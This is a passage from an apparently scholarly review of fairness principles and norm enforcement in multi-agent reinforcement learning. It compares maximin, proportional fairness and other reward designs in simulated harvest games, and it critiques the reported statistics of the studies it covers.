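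In the main test, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours. A colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group gains by agreeing on one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. Across 20 training runs, the dominant colour's average share of the field rose above 50%. Total reward also rose, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment.

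The group does not always settle on a good colour. If agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those who don't, the classifiers learn the pattern and the agents reinforce it. Some groups ended up with mostly blue fields, although no agent likes blue best. Maximin would not have prevented this. If every agent eats the same number of berries, a blue field gives every agent a reward of 1 per berry, while a red field gives half of them 2 and the other half 1. The minimum is 1 in both cases. Red is better by leximin, and blue is better by the Gini index.

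Vinitsky and colleagues stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps, because in their version of Cleanup the gains faded when the classifiers kept learning. From then on, each agent's standard for what deserves punishment is fixed, so an early mistake in it can also last, although the agent's behaviour can still change.

The classifier works from a single image, and an agent's colour in that image shows what it last planted. The method would not prevent the classifier from learning to punish a colour that an agent could not change. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games their design might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

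In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found that a pointless rule can be useful. Their agents foraged for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison acted late, so agents had trouble linking the illness to the berry. When eating the berry was taboo, other agents punished it at once, and agents learned to avoid it sooner. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, raised overall returns further. Köster and colleagues explain that pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and obey norms in general.

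Overall returns don't show which agents the practice harms. In the colours harvest, where each agent can collect berries of only one colour, a taboo on a harmless colour could starve the one agent that depends on that colour. The group's total return might still rise, and the agents that enforced the taboo would have no reason to notice the harm.

### Signals softer than punishment

Hints of disapproval, such as a cold look, may influence behaviour with less damage than punishments such as fines. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) tests this in a simulated pandemic with 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start. A norm bars infected agents from the park, the café and the vaccination clinic. Healthy agents can force a violator into quarantine, warn it explicitly, or give a hint, such as acting coldly. The receiver treats warnings and hints as possible sanctions,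 giving a warning 50% of the weight of a real sanction and a hint 30%.

Tzeng and colleagues set the total chance of a response at 38% in every society with enforcement, to keep the amount of information equal. One society used only sanctions. The others used sanctions 20% of the time and a softer signal 18% of the time. In two of them, agents also gave themselves a reward of 0.5 for keeping the norm or a penalty of 0.5 for breaking it.

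| Society | Healthy | Dead | Vaccinated | Goal satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions only | 77.6% | 19.8% | 36.7% | 0.26 |
| Sanctions and warnings | 76.3% | 20.8% | 35.3% | 0.26 |
| Sanctions, expressed emotions and self-directed guilt | 67.1% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 0.23 |
| Sanctions, hints and self-directed guilt | 97.5% | 2.1% | 93.6% | 0.31 |

The society with hints did far better than the rest. In the third row, guilt and expressed emotions replaced nearly half the sanctions and more agents died, which suggests that built-in guilt may not be able to stand in for enforcement. Warnings about future sanctions did no better than plain sanctions. Only guilt combined with hints about what might follow produced the large gain, and these experiments do not separate the two well enough to explain why.

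Much of the gain probably came from vaccination. In a society with no enforcement, 82.4% of agents got vaccinated, more than twice the share under sanctions alone. Sanctions discouraged vaccination, possibly because the norm covers the clinic and observers mistake a healthy agent for a sick one 20% of the time. A healthy agent on its way to be vaccinated could therefore end up in quarantine. This would not explain why hints reversed the effect.

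Tzeng and colleagues measured averages and totals for each society, so their results do not show how the burden of wrongful quarantines was distributed among agents. Comparing the societies in the table strictly by their worst-off agent would not distinguish them, because agents died in all of them.

### What enforcement costs

The fines in Harvest kept the orchard alive but used up much of the harvest. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ask when such spending is worth it. They consider an institution that either rewards cooperators or punishes defectors, and measure welfare as everyone's total payoff minus what the institution spends.

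If the institution spends an amount $\theta$ on rewarding an agent with efficiency $a$, the agent gains $a\theta$ and welfare immediately changes by $(a-1)\theta$. If it spends $\theta$ on a punishment with efficiency $\hat{a}$, the agent loses $\hat{a}\theta$ and welfare changes by $-(1+\hat{a})\theta$. When both efficiencies are 0.8, spending 1 on a reward lowers welfare by 0.2, while spending 1 on a punishment lowers it by 1.8. By the same arithmetic, each successful fine in Harvest immediately lowers welfare by 51, so it has to prevent at least that much damage to be worthwhile.

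Nguyen and colleagues proved that the best amount to spend is either nothing or close to the amount that cancels the advantage of defecting. For punishment, it was often nothing, and was typically positive only when cooperation brought an exceptionally large benefit. Their main example uses a benefit 25 times the cost. They also derived a condition under which reward beats punishment at every level of spending per agent. If reward and punishment are equally efficient, the threshold for a population of 100 is an efficiency of only about 0.09.

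The agents in this model copy others who earn more, whereas the berry agents learn from their own rewards, so the exact thresholds may not carry over, but the basic accounting does. It also helps explain why the berry worlds look so harmonious, since the 0.5 that an agent earns for throwing a berry is an institutional reward that nobody has to fund. A real institution would have to raise the money. If it charged every agent equally, the worst-off would pay as much as the rest, and a measure of total welfare would not reflect how the charge was divided.

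### Stable norms that are unfair

A group can also enforce a norm by refusing to help those who break it. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) studies this with a donation game, in which a donor can give up 1 unit of payoff to give a recipient 5. Every agent has a public reputation, good or bad, and belongs to either a majority group (90% of the population) or a minority group (10%). After each decision, a judging norm assigns the donor a new reputation, which can depend on whether the donor gave, whether the recipient had a good reputation, and whether the two belong to the same group.

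That makes 256 possible norms. Combined with every strategy that each group might follow, they give 65,536 cases, and Smit and Santos checked which ones are stable, meaning that no agent can do better by switching to a different strategy. Universal refusal to donate is stable under every norm. Outside that case, only 96 combinations are stable:

- In 18, both groups ignore group identity.
- In 10, both groups discriminate.
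- In 68, the majority discriminates and the minority never donates.

A norm that excludes a minority can look successful if it is judged by how often agents cooperate. Suppose 90% of agents belong to a majority whose members always donate to one another and never to the minority, and minority members never donate. Each donation costs the donor 1 and gives the recipient 5. If agents meet at random and make no mistakes, 81% of encounters end in a donation. A majority member earns an average of $0.9 \times (5 - 1) = 3.6$, and a minority member earns 0. If the norm lets agents refuse outsiders without harming their own reputations, a majority member who helps an outsider pays the cost and gains nothing, so the reputation system sustains the exclusion as well as the cooperation.

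Smit and Santos measure fairness as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's. The ratio is 0 in this example and 1 if everybody donates. But it can also be high in a society where almost nobody donates and both groups do badly, and the Gini index has the same problem. The minimum payoff is high only if the worse-off group does well, so it is low both in this example and in that society.

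Some judging norms keep cooperation both stable and fair. Under Stern Judging, it is good to help someone with a good reputation or to refuse someone with a bad one, and the opposite choices are bad. Simple Standing is more lenient, and only refusing to help someone with a good reputation is bad. The norms with the highest cooperation and fairness all apply one of these two rules to encounters within groups and one to encounters between groups. The two rules can differ, so a norm that treats outsiders differently can still support a fair result.

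Agents may not learn to behave this way even if the behavior is stable. Smit and Santos also trained 50 agents by $Q$-learning, 45 in the majority and 5 in the minority, with the benefit raised to 10 times the cost. Several norms that had looked good in theory now produced less cooperation, less fairness or both, while Stern Judging lost very little. At lower benefits, even Stern Judging often failed unless some agents started out willing to help anyone with a good reputation. The agents were also given the judging norm, so these results show which norm a designer should choose, but not whether agents would arrive at it themselves.

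### When an agent should break a norm

If enforcement can protect an unfair norm, a fair agent may sometimes have to disobey. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that an institution's response to an intentional violation should depend on the agent's reason. The institution should punish a driverless taxi that speeds to save time, but waive the penalty if the passenger has a medical emergency. It should still punish an agent that openly breaks a norm to protest against it, but record the act as a sign that the norm may need reform. It should also punish trolls, which break norms for show, and give them no influence over reform.

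In the berry worlds, such a record could reveal a norm that leaves one agent to starve. Agents that learn from public sanctions have no equivalent, because they see that a punishment took place but not the offender's reasons. Slavkovik and colleagues present a conceptual design without experiments. It relies on agents that can give reasons for their actions, which a plain $Q$-network cannot do.

Elessar, an agent framework from 2020, addresses the choice from the agent's side. Its agents act for human users, and they decide what to do in a given social context by weighing the values of the people affected. For example, suppose a norm forbids sharing a friend's location, and the friend's worried parent asks for it. The friend cares about privacy and the parent about safety. Invented scores show how the answer depends on the criterion:

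| Action | User | Friend | Parent | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the norm | 3 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Break the norm | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Following the norm gives the higher sum, but breaking it is the better choice under maximin. Elessar uses multicriteria decision making, a family of methods that score each option on several criteria to find the best compromise, rather than relying on the sum alone.

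The simulations used to test Elessar drew on a survey of people's values and attitudes. Fairness was judged partly by a Rawlsian standard, on which Elessar agents did better than baseline agents, and they also gave users a satisfactory social experience. These results held across societies of different sizes and with different numbers of connections between agents. Unlike a RAWL·E agent, which measures well-being by food and health, an Elessar agent can treat two people in the same situation differently because they care about different things. It therefore depends on what people report about their values, and someone who has learned to expect little may report being content with an unfair norm.

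## Maximin agents compared with agents that have no fairness principle

Woodgate and colleagues tested the effect of the maximin sanction by comparing a society of four baseline agents with a society of four RAWL·E agents. Each society played 2,000 test episodes in the capabilities harvest, where tall and short agents see different berries, and 2,000 in the allotment harvest, where each agent can pick berries only on its own plot. The researchers predicted that the RAWL·E society would have less inequality, a higher minimum experience, higher social welfare and longer episodes.

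They tested each difference with the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the values from both societies together and checks whether one society's values tend to rank higher. They counted a difference as significant if $p < 0.01$. To measure its size they used Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two means divided by a pooled standard deviation. For groups of equal size,

$$d = \frac{|\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2|}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}}.$$

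On their scale, an effect is negligible below 0.2, small from 0.2, medium from 0.5 and large from 0.8. An asterisk in the table marks a difference they report as significant.

| Measure | Capabilities: baseline | Capabilities: RAWL·E | $d$ | Allotment: baseline | Allotment: RAWL·E | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1.58* | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.58* |
| Gini index of berries eaten | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.63* | 0.14 | 0.06 | 1.32* |
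| Minimum well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 3.71* | 7.18 | 10.82 | 3.09* |
| Minimum berries eaten | 3.62 | 3.98 | 0.15 | 3.79 | 4.50 | 0.27 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 0.45 | 51.50 | 59.80 | 0.64* |
| Total berries eaten | 16.52 | 16.96 | 0.04 | 18.94 | 20.60 | 0.14 |
| Episode length | 38.07 | 40.50 | 0.18* | 47.36 | 48.19 | 0.11* |

### Who gained

The RAWL·E society did better than the baseline society in all 14 comparisons. The clearest gain was for the worst-off agent, which maximin is meant to protect. In the allotment harvest, this agent could survive for another 10.8 steps on average, compared with 7.2 in the baseline society, an increase of about half. In the capabilities harvest, the increase was about a third.

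The better-off agents do not seem to have lost well-being as inequality fell. If the total covers all four agents, subtracting the minimum gives the combined well-being of the other three. In the capabilities harvest, those three averaged 9.8 each in both societies, so the whole gain went to the worst-off agent. In the allotment harvest, their average was higher with maximin, at 16.3 compared with 14.8 without it. Some individuals could still have lost out, because these figures are averages over many moments and different agents may be worst off at different times.

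Sharing alone cannot explain the higher totals, because a throw only moves well-being from one agent to another. The RAWL·E agents must also have gathered more berries, or lost fewer berries when agents died carrying them. The published measures do not show which.

Average episode length differed little between baseline and RAWL·E agents, by less than one step in the allotment harvest and about two and a half in the capabilities harvest. However, the limit of 50 steps left little room for improvement. In the allotment harvest, baseline episodes already lasted 47.4 steps on average, and RAWL·E episodes lasted 48.2.

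Woodgate and colleagues make two incorrect statements about these results and a third with weak support. In the text, they give 20.60 as the baseline society's total well-being in the allotment harvest, but their table lists 51.50. The RAWL·E society's total for berries eaten is 20.60, so the number was probably copied from the wrong row. The error makes total well-being appear almost three times as high under maximin as in the baseline, when it was only 16% higher. They also describe 3.09 as the largest effect on minimum well-being, although their appendix lists 3.71 for the capabilities harvest. In their summary, they base the claim that social welfare improved on berries eaten, which did not differ significantly in either harvest. Total well-being would have been better evidence, at least in the allotment harvest.

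Woodgate and colleagues find the benefit more apparent in the allotment harvest and attribute this to the smaller grid in the capabilities harvest, where agents have to move around one another to reach berries. That may be part of the reason, but the baseline society was also much more unequal in the allotment harvest, which left more to correct. An agent there also can't leave a poor plot, and its neighbours can help only by throwing it berries.

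### How the throwing norms differed

The RAWL·E society used its throwing norms more often than the baseline society. Numerosity, the number of times agents used a norm, was 82% higher in the capabilities harvest and 59% higher in the allotment harvest. Average fitness was also higher.

The effect sizes that Woodgate and colleagues report for these differences do not match their means and standard deviations. For numerosity in the capabilities harvest, the means are 14.61 and 26.58, with standard deviations of 16.4 and 20.54. The pooled standard deviation is about 18.6, so $d = 11.97/18.6 \approx 0.64$, but they report 0.25.

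| Harvest | Measure | Baseline | RAWL·E | Printed $d$ | Recomputed $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Fitness | 25.61 | 57.62 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Capabilities | Numerosity | 14.61 | 26.58 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Allotment | Fitness | 46.50 | 64.34 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Allotment | Numerosity | 26.32 | 41.94 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

Unequal group sizes can't explain the mismatch, because a pooled standard deviation always lies between the two groups' standard deviations. For numerosity in the capabilities harvest, $d$ must therefore be between 0.58 and 0.73. The other three printed values are also outside their possible ranges. The same formula reproduces the effect sizes for well-being, berries and episode length, so the problem seems confined to the norms. Woodgate and colleagues appear to have understated their result, since the difference in how often agents used the throwing norms is medium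 by their own scale, not small.

Fitness is a less reliable comparison because its formula includes the shaped reward. A throw that raises the minimum earns a RAWL·E agent 0.9 and a baseline agent 0.5, so the same throw counts for 80% more fitness in the RAWL·E society. In the capabilities harvest, average fitness divided by average numerosity was 2.17 for RAWL·E agents and 1.75 for baseline agents. If the RAWL·E ratio were also 1.75, the gap in fitness would shrink by about a third.

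The allotment harvest gives the opposite result, with 1.53 for RAWL·E agents and 1.77 for baseline agents. This may be because many throws there happened at steps when the minimum fell, so the agent earned only 0.1 for them. The norms may also have been older, and fitness decays with age. Either way, the higher fitness in that harvest comes from more frequent use.

Woodgate and colleagues also conclude that the RAWL·E society's throwing norms are more general. The evidence comes mainly from the capabilities harvest. After merging, baseline agents have four throwing rules there, all of which require medium health, while RAWL·E agents have two, one of which has high health as its only condition. In the allotment harvest, both societies have the same number of throwing rules, and the RAWL·E rules still carry several conditions.

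Even there, it may partly reflect the agents' better condition. The baseline list for that harvest has no rules for high health, possibly because the four agents were rarely healthy enough to develop any in common. The allotment harvest allows a more direct comparison, because both societies have rules for healthy agents with some berries in their bags. Under these rules, baseline agents eat, while RAWL·E agents throw under some conditions and eat under others, roughly as a designer would hope.

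None of these figures show who received the berries. Counting the throws that reached the worst-off agent would test the proposed mechanism directly, and the simulation could easily record this.

### What the significance tests compared

In the table of outcomes, the allotment harvest shows a significant difference in episode length ($d = 0.11$) but no significant difference in minimum berries ($d = 0.27$). If both tests used 2,000 values from each society, the larger effect should have been clearly significant too.

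The tests probably used different units. At this threshold, a difference usually becomes significant once $d$ is above about 0.08 with 2,000 values per group, or about 0.53 with 50. Apart from episode length, every significant result in the table has a $d$ of at least 0.63, and every non-significant result has a $d$ of 0.45 or less. This fits tests on 50 values per society, one for each step, averaged over the episodes, as the figure captions also suggest. Episode length has only one value per episode, so that test probably used all 2,000.

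Woodgate and colleagues say that they chose the Mann-Whitney test because the sample size $k$, which is the number of agents, is small. Here $k$ is four. But with four values per group, the eight ranks can be divided between the societies in only 70 ways, so the lowest possible two-sided $p$-value is $2/70 \approx 0.029$ and no result could have reached 0.01.

If the unit of analysis is the step, the effect sizes for minimum well-being are misleadingly large. An agent's well-being drops by 1 at every step unless it gets a berry, so the minimum must vary considerably within any single episode. Yet the baseline society's standard deviation in the allotment harvest is only 0.23. Averaging each step over 2,000 episodes would remove most of the variation and leave a nearly flat curve. A $d$ of 3.09 would normally mean that a random RAWL·E value is higher than a random baseline value about 99%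 of the time. Here it probably means that one average curve lies well above another, and it doesn't show how often the worst-off agent does better in an individual episode.

With berry counts, the test can instead miss a real difference, because the counts climb throughout an episode and this climb accounts for most of their standard deviation. Suppose the worst-off agent's average count rises steadily from zero in both societies and is 19% higher in the RAWL·E society at every step, which is the size of the reported difference in the allotment harvest. A Mann-Whitney test on 50 values from each society, one per step, would give a $p$-value of about 0.16, because it ignores which values belong to the same step. So the absence of a significant difference in berries eaten is weak evidence that the societies ate equally well.

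The flat curves also suggest that the minimum probably excludes dead agents. In the capabilities harvest, at least about a quarter of baseline episodes ended early because every agent had died, yet the average minimum barely changed between steps. If dead agents counted as zero, the minimum should have fallen as deaths accumulated, unless the agents in societies that died out all died at nearly the same time. Excluding dead agents makes the society with more deaths look better than it was, and the baseline society's shorter episodes suggest that it had more deaths. Maximin's real benefit to the worst-off may therefore be larger than the table suggests.

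A better analysis would calculate one number per episode for each measure, such as the worst-off agent's final berry count, and compare those numbers. Readers could then see how much the results vary between episodes and how often maximin fails to help.

### The number of trained societies

A larger uncertainty is how much the results depend on the particular training run, and even a perfect analysis of the 2,000 episodes would not remove it. Deep Q-networks start from random weights and learn from partly random experience, so two training runs with identical settings can produce agents that behave differently. When several agents learn at once, an early chance event can also push the whole group towards one pattern or another. Woodgate and colleagues do not state how many societies of each type they trained. The 2,000 episodes may all come from a single trained society, with only the berry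 positions and turn order changing between them.

In that case, more episodes would give a more precise comparison of those two societies, but not of the two designs. For a claim about designs, the sample size is the number of trained societies. If one society of each type played in each harvest and chance in training alone decided which did better, the RAWL·E society would still lead in both harvests one time in four.

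Some evidence suggests that luck is not the whole explanation. The gap in inequality is large, and the RAWL·E society leads on every measure. In their appendix, Woodgate and colleagues say that the results were consistent across the other settings they tried, which included two agents instead of four, smaller grids, and 8 or 16 berries instead of 12. If they trained new agents for these settings, this amounts to an informal replication. But they give no numbers for these settings, so readers can't tell how much the benefit varied or whether it ever nearly disappeared.

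The published code should show how the test script loads or trains its agents, and anyone with the code could train 20 societies of each type. Vinitsky and colleagues did 20 runs in their study of public sanctions, where a single run could have missed the groups that settled on a colour nobody liked best.

### Whether maximin caused the difference

Woodgate and colleagues see the simplicity of their scenarios as the main threat to validity. They accept that it limits how far the results apply to the real world, but say they aimed to show how to put normative ethics into practice, not to capture realism. They add that the agent's architecture is separate from the environment, and that designers can use shaped rewards with many learning algorithms and in many settings.

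This is a reasonable defence of using a small garden, but it does not justify the choice of comparison. Demonstrating that maximin works still requires evidence that maximin, and not some other difference between the agents, produced the result. The comparison already controls for one potential difference, because both kinds of agent observe everyone's well-being. RAWL·E agents therefore do not do better just because they have more information.

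The lower food rewards for RAWL·E agents are a less successful control. The outcome measures count berries and steps of life, so extra reward could have raised them only by changing behaviour. Lower food rewards can also change behaviour, by making sharing relatively more rewarding. A baseline agent earns 2.0 for picking and eating a berry and 1.5 for picking and throwing one, or 75% as much. For a RAWL·E agent, before any sanction, the figures are 1.6 and 1.3, or 81%. There was no third society with the lower rewards but no sanction, so it is impossible to tell how much of the extra throwing comes from this difference.

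The experiment also lacks a control society that receives a bonus of the same size for something other than fairness, so it cannot separate the effect of maximin from that of a general concern for others. For example, the sanction could depend on the well-being of one randomly chosen neighbour instead of the worst-off agent, with the same values of +0.4, 0 and −0.4. If this raised the minimum in the allotment harvest to nearly 10.8, a general concern for others would be enough and maximin would add little. If the minimum stayed near 7.2, that would be strong evidence that attention to the worst-off matters.

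Woodgate and colleagues call their baseline "cooperative" because it includes the reward of 0.5 for every throw. This reward appears to encourage sharing, since baseline agents also developed throwing norms and used them often. The experiment therefore does not show whether maximin would produce sharing by itself. In the first worked example of the sanction, a RAWL·E agent received 0.9 for throwing its berry to the worst-off agent and 0.4 for eating it. Without the reward for throwing, it would receive 0.4 either way. The sanction may therefore depend on that reward to make throwing the better choice, and a designer whose environment does not already reward helping should not expect the same results from a sanction of this size.

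Woodgate and colleagues propose testing a variety of principles next, because any single principle can lead to unintuitive outcomes. Woodgate and Ajmeri's later experiments with PriENE include societies that follow other principles, and these societies are closer to the missing control than the baseline is.

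## Maximin compared with other fairness principles

PriENE, which Woodgate and Ajmeri tested in the colours harvest, combines maximin with utilitarianism, egalitarianism and egoism. It gives itself the same kind of before-and-after sanction as a RAWL·E agent, but does so separately for minimum well-being (maximin), total well-being (utilitarianism) and the differences between agents (egalitarianism). It measures these differences as $\sum_i |u_i - \mu|$, where $\mu$ is the average well-being, and adds the average of the three sanctions to its reward. Egoism is ordinary $Q$-learning from the agent's own reward.

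Four other societies each follow one principle. Every society played 1,000 episodes, and the table shows the average berry counts at the end of an episode.

| Society | Minimum berries | Total berries | Gini index | Episode length | Maximum berries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | 2.06 | 69.12 | 0.43 | 95.08 | 35.48 |
| Utilitarian | 1.96 | 77.14 | 0.48 | 100.55 | 42.90 |
| Maximin | 2.09 | 79.51 | 0.42 | 106.20 | 37.95 |
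| Egalitarian | 3.23 | 65.82 | 0.38 | 94.83 | 29.28 |
| PriENE | 2.81 | 78.64 | 0.37 | 106.85 | 35.00 |

The maximin society collected the most berries in total, but its worst-off agent ended with barely more than the worst-off egoist. The worst-off agent in the egalitarian society ended with 57% more than the worst-off egoist, the highest minimum of any society, but that society collected the fewest berries in total. Much of maximin's higher total comes from longer episodes, since its society lasted 12% longer than the egoists' and collected only about 3% more berries per step.

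Woodgate and Ajmeri point out that PriENE had less inequality than the egalitarian society, a higher minimum than the maximin society and a higher total than the utilitarian society. Each comparison is only with the society whose principle targets that measure. But PriENE had a lower minimum than the egalitarian society and a lower total than the maximin society.

Woodgate and Ajmeri call these results preliminary and publish only averages, without standard deviations or tests. The gap of 0.03 berries between maximin and egoism is almost certainly too small to mean anything. It would be twice its standard error only if the worst-off agent's berry count had a standard deviation below about 0.34, which would require that agent to end nearly every episode with exactly two berries. The egalitarian lead is too large to come from variation between episodes, but it could still come from luck in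 training, since they do not say how many societies of each type they trained.

The RAWL·E experiment lacked a control society with a similar bonus for something other than the worst-off agent's position. If the lead is real, it is relevant to that gap, because a general dislike of differences helped the worst-off agent more here than a sanction tied to that agent's position.

### Why aiming at the minimum may not raise it

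Woodgate and Ajmeri do not explain the weak maximin result, so any explanation is conjecture. The most likely one is that the maximin sanction often gives the agent nothing to learn from. In the earlier example of a tie, four agents have well-being of (37, 7, 7, 17) and agent 1 has a berry.

| Agent 1's act | Well-being afterwards | Minimum | Total | Sum of differences from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
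| (before acting) | (37, 7, 7, 17) | 7 | 68 | 40 |
| Throw to agent 3 | (26, 6, 16, 16) | 6 | 64 | 20 |
| Eat | (36, 6, 6, 16) | 6 | 64 | 40 |

Hunger lowers everyone's well-being by the same amount, so the minimum and the total fall whatever agent 1 does, and the maximin and utilitarian sanctions are negative for both acts. Hunger leaves the differences between agents unchanged, and the egalitarian sanction is positive for throwing and zero for eating. The egalitarian sanction therefore reflects what the agents did, while the other two often reflect only the passing of time. This holds only if the agent compares well-being after everyone has acted. If it does so right after its own turn, agent 1's own hunger also narrows the differences, and the egalitarian sanction is positive for both acts.

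The example also suggests why averaging works reasonably well. With three sanctions of equal size, a PriENE agent receives a third of a full negative sanction for throwing and two thirds for eating, so it still learns to prefer throwing. Woodgate and Ajmeri mention two alternatives, applying a negative sanction if any principle gives one or applying the most common sanction. Both would penalise the two acts equally here, so the agent would no longer learn from the sanctions to prefer throwing.

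A second possible reason is that the sanction and the results measure different things. The sanction depends on the lowest well-being at each moment, which may belong to different agents at different times, so raising it does not necessarily help the agent that ends the episode with the fewest berries. The possible reward for letting the poorest agent die is a less likely reason. Such a death would usually reduce the differences between agents too, yet the egalitarian society did not suffer from this reward.

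The utilitarian society's inequality is easier to understand because a throw doesn't change the total, so it earns no utilitarian credit unless it keeps an agent alive.

### Proportional fairness in Cleanup

Maximin gives an agent credit only for helping the very worst-off. Proportional fairness gives credit for helping anyone, with more for helping those who have less. Xu and colleagues built it into agents for Cleanup, the game with the polluted river. Each agent $i$ tries to maximise

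$$J_i = \log V_i + \alpha \sum_{j \ne i} \log V_j,$$

averaged over starting positions. $V_j$ is the total reward that agent $j$ can expect from the start of the episode, with later rewards discounted, and $\alpha$ is the level of altruism, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (everyone counts equally).

A small change in $V_j$ changes $\log V_j$ by that amount divided by $V_j$. So when the agent adjusts its policy, it divides each agent's expected gain by what that agent already expects to get. Suppose four agents expect 20, 10, 5 and 2 apples. At full altruism, a small gain for each has the following weight.

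| Objective | Agent with 20 | Agent with 10 | Agent with 5 | Agent with 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional fairness | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Logarithms also reduce the altruism that cooperation requires. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 1 when one player exploits the other. If the players add up plain payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator is the better choice once $3 + 3\alpha \ge 4 + \alpha$, so $\alpha$ must be at least 0.5. With logarithms, Xu and colleagues' condition is

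$$\alpha \ge \frac{\log 4 - \log 3}{\log 3 - \log 1} \approx 0.26.$$

The defector's gain from 3 to 4 shrinks on a logarithmic scale relative to the victim's loss from 3 to 1.

In the experiments, seven agents with separate networks played episodes of 100 steps. Xu and colleagues kept the episodes short so that agents starting near the apples would have an advantage. At full altruism, the proportionally fair group ended training at about 120 apples per episode, with all seven agents eating similar numbers. The group trained on total reward levelled off near 40. Only two of its agents learned to harvest, while the others cleaned the river or did nothing. Its Gini index was close to 0.8. If the two harvesters had shared all the apples equally, the index would have been 0.71, so one of them probably ate most of the apples.

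The agents trained to maximise the total produced a third as much. By definition, no policy has a higher expected total than the best utilitarian one, so these agents must have learned a policy far from the best. Xu and colleagues attribute this to each agent being rewarded for apples that others pick, regardless of what it does, which hides the effect of its own actions. On this account, proportional fairness did better because it was easier to learn from. The result is therefore not evidence that a high total requires fairness.

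The results at partial altruism support this explanation. With the more stable of two learning algorithms, the fair agents collected the most apples at an altruism level of $\alpha = 0.7$. At full altruism, where other agents' rewards weigh most, they had their worst results for both apples and equality. The harvest also dropped at $\alpha = 0.2$, because the agents had less reason to coordinate on cleaning. The other algorithm did best at $\alpha = 0.5$, but its training was very unstable. Xu and colleagues report the utilitarian objective only at full altruism, so a partly altruistic utilitarian group might have come closer to the fair group's results.

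They also acknowledge that they have no proof that the agents converge to an equilibrium, and that the theory behind the more stable algorithm does not cover their change to it. They would like to see the utilitarian objective paired with newer algorithms. Apples grew back too quickly for seven agents to cause real scarcity, so the experiment does not test how proportional fairness divides a supply that is too small for everyone. The experiment also did not include a maximin group.

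### Altruism and fairness as separate settings

Xu and colleagues' formula varies the degree of altruism but fixes the form of fairness, whereas Wei and colleagues' utility function can vary both. It applies the power mean to the agents' future returns, with one parameter for the weight an agent gives itself and another, the exponent $\rho$, for its aversion to inequality. The paper compares this design only with older kinds of agent: selfish agents, utilitarian agents and the inequity-averse agents of 2018, whose rewards include terms for envy and guilt. It appeared online in July 2026 but carries the header of a 2022 conference.

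The main experiments used pairs of agents that weighted their own return at 0.3 and their partner's at 0.7. A pair's equality score is 1 minus the ratio of the difference between the two rewards to their sum, so the poorer agent's reward is half the total times the score. The "poorer agent" columns are approximate because they were calculated this way from published averages. All rewards are per time step.

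| Agents | Cleanup: total | Equality | Poorer agent | Harvest: total | Equality | Poorer agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Utilitarian | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.20 |

The combined utility gave the best result for the poorer agent in both games. In Cleanup, both agents with this utility cleaned the river in nine of ten training runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse pairs. The selfish and utilitarian pairs always split into one cleaner and one free rider. Equality was again a poor substitute for the minimum payoff in Harvest, where the selfish pair was the most equal but its poorer agent earned slightly less than the poorer agent in the utilitarian pair.

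The comparison with inequity aversion is weaker than it looks. In Cleanup, the inequity-averse total differs from the combined-utility total by only 0.17, while its standard error is about 0.19, based on a printed standard deviation of 0.60 over ten runs. (If 0.60 is a misprint for 0.06, the difference is clear.) In Harvest, all the methods used a single random seed. Wei and colleagues also tuned their own agents but describe no such tuning for the inequity-averse ones.

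Varying one setting at a time in Cleanup separated the effects of concern for others and dislike of inequality. Agents that gave more weight to their partners did more cleaning and shared it more evenly, but the division became very unequal when they gave themselves almost no weight. Agents with a stronger dislike of inequality did about the same total amount of cleaning but divided it more evenly. An agent can therefore care a lot about others and still accept a very unequal division of work.

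One Harvest test, with five agents, comes close to testing maximin. Moving $\rho$ from 1 to −1 made no clear difference. At −10, where the power mean is close to the minimum, the agents did better, but their performance still declined during training. Wei and colleagues conclude that fairness alone is not strong enough to prevent overharvesting.

### Earlier fair learners and a successor

*Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang and Lu, 2019) introduced an agent called FEN and compared it with other agents, including ones all trained to maximise the result of the worst-off. A FEN agent is rewarded more when the group's average is high and its own result is close to that average. A controller inside each FEN agent switches between a selfish policy and others that leave resources to the rest of the group.

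In one task, ten agents chased ghosts, and each catch made an agent bigger and faster, so early winners tended to keep winning. The agents trained on the minimum caught 18 ghosts in total, fewer than the 84 caught by agents moving at random, and their worst-off member caught none. FEN agents caught 830, and their worst-off member caught 79. Jiang and Lu explain that the minimum was always close to zero, so the agents trained on it could not learn a reasonable policy. In another task, where four agents shared one resource and an equal share would be 0.25, the worst-off agent's share was 0.07 under the minimum objective and 0.18 under FEN. These results support the conjecture about PriENE, since here too agents achieved a higher minimum by learning from something else.

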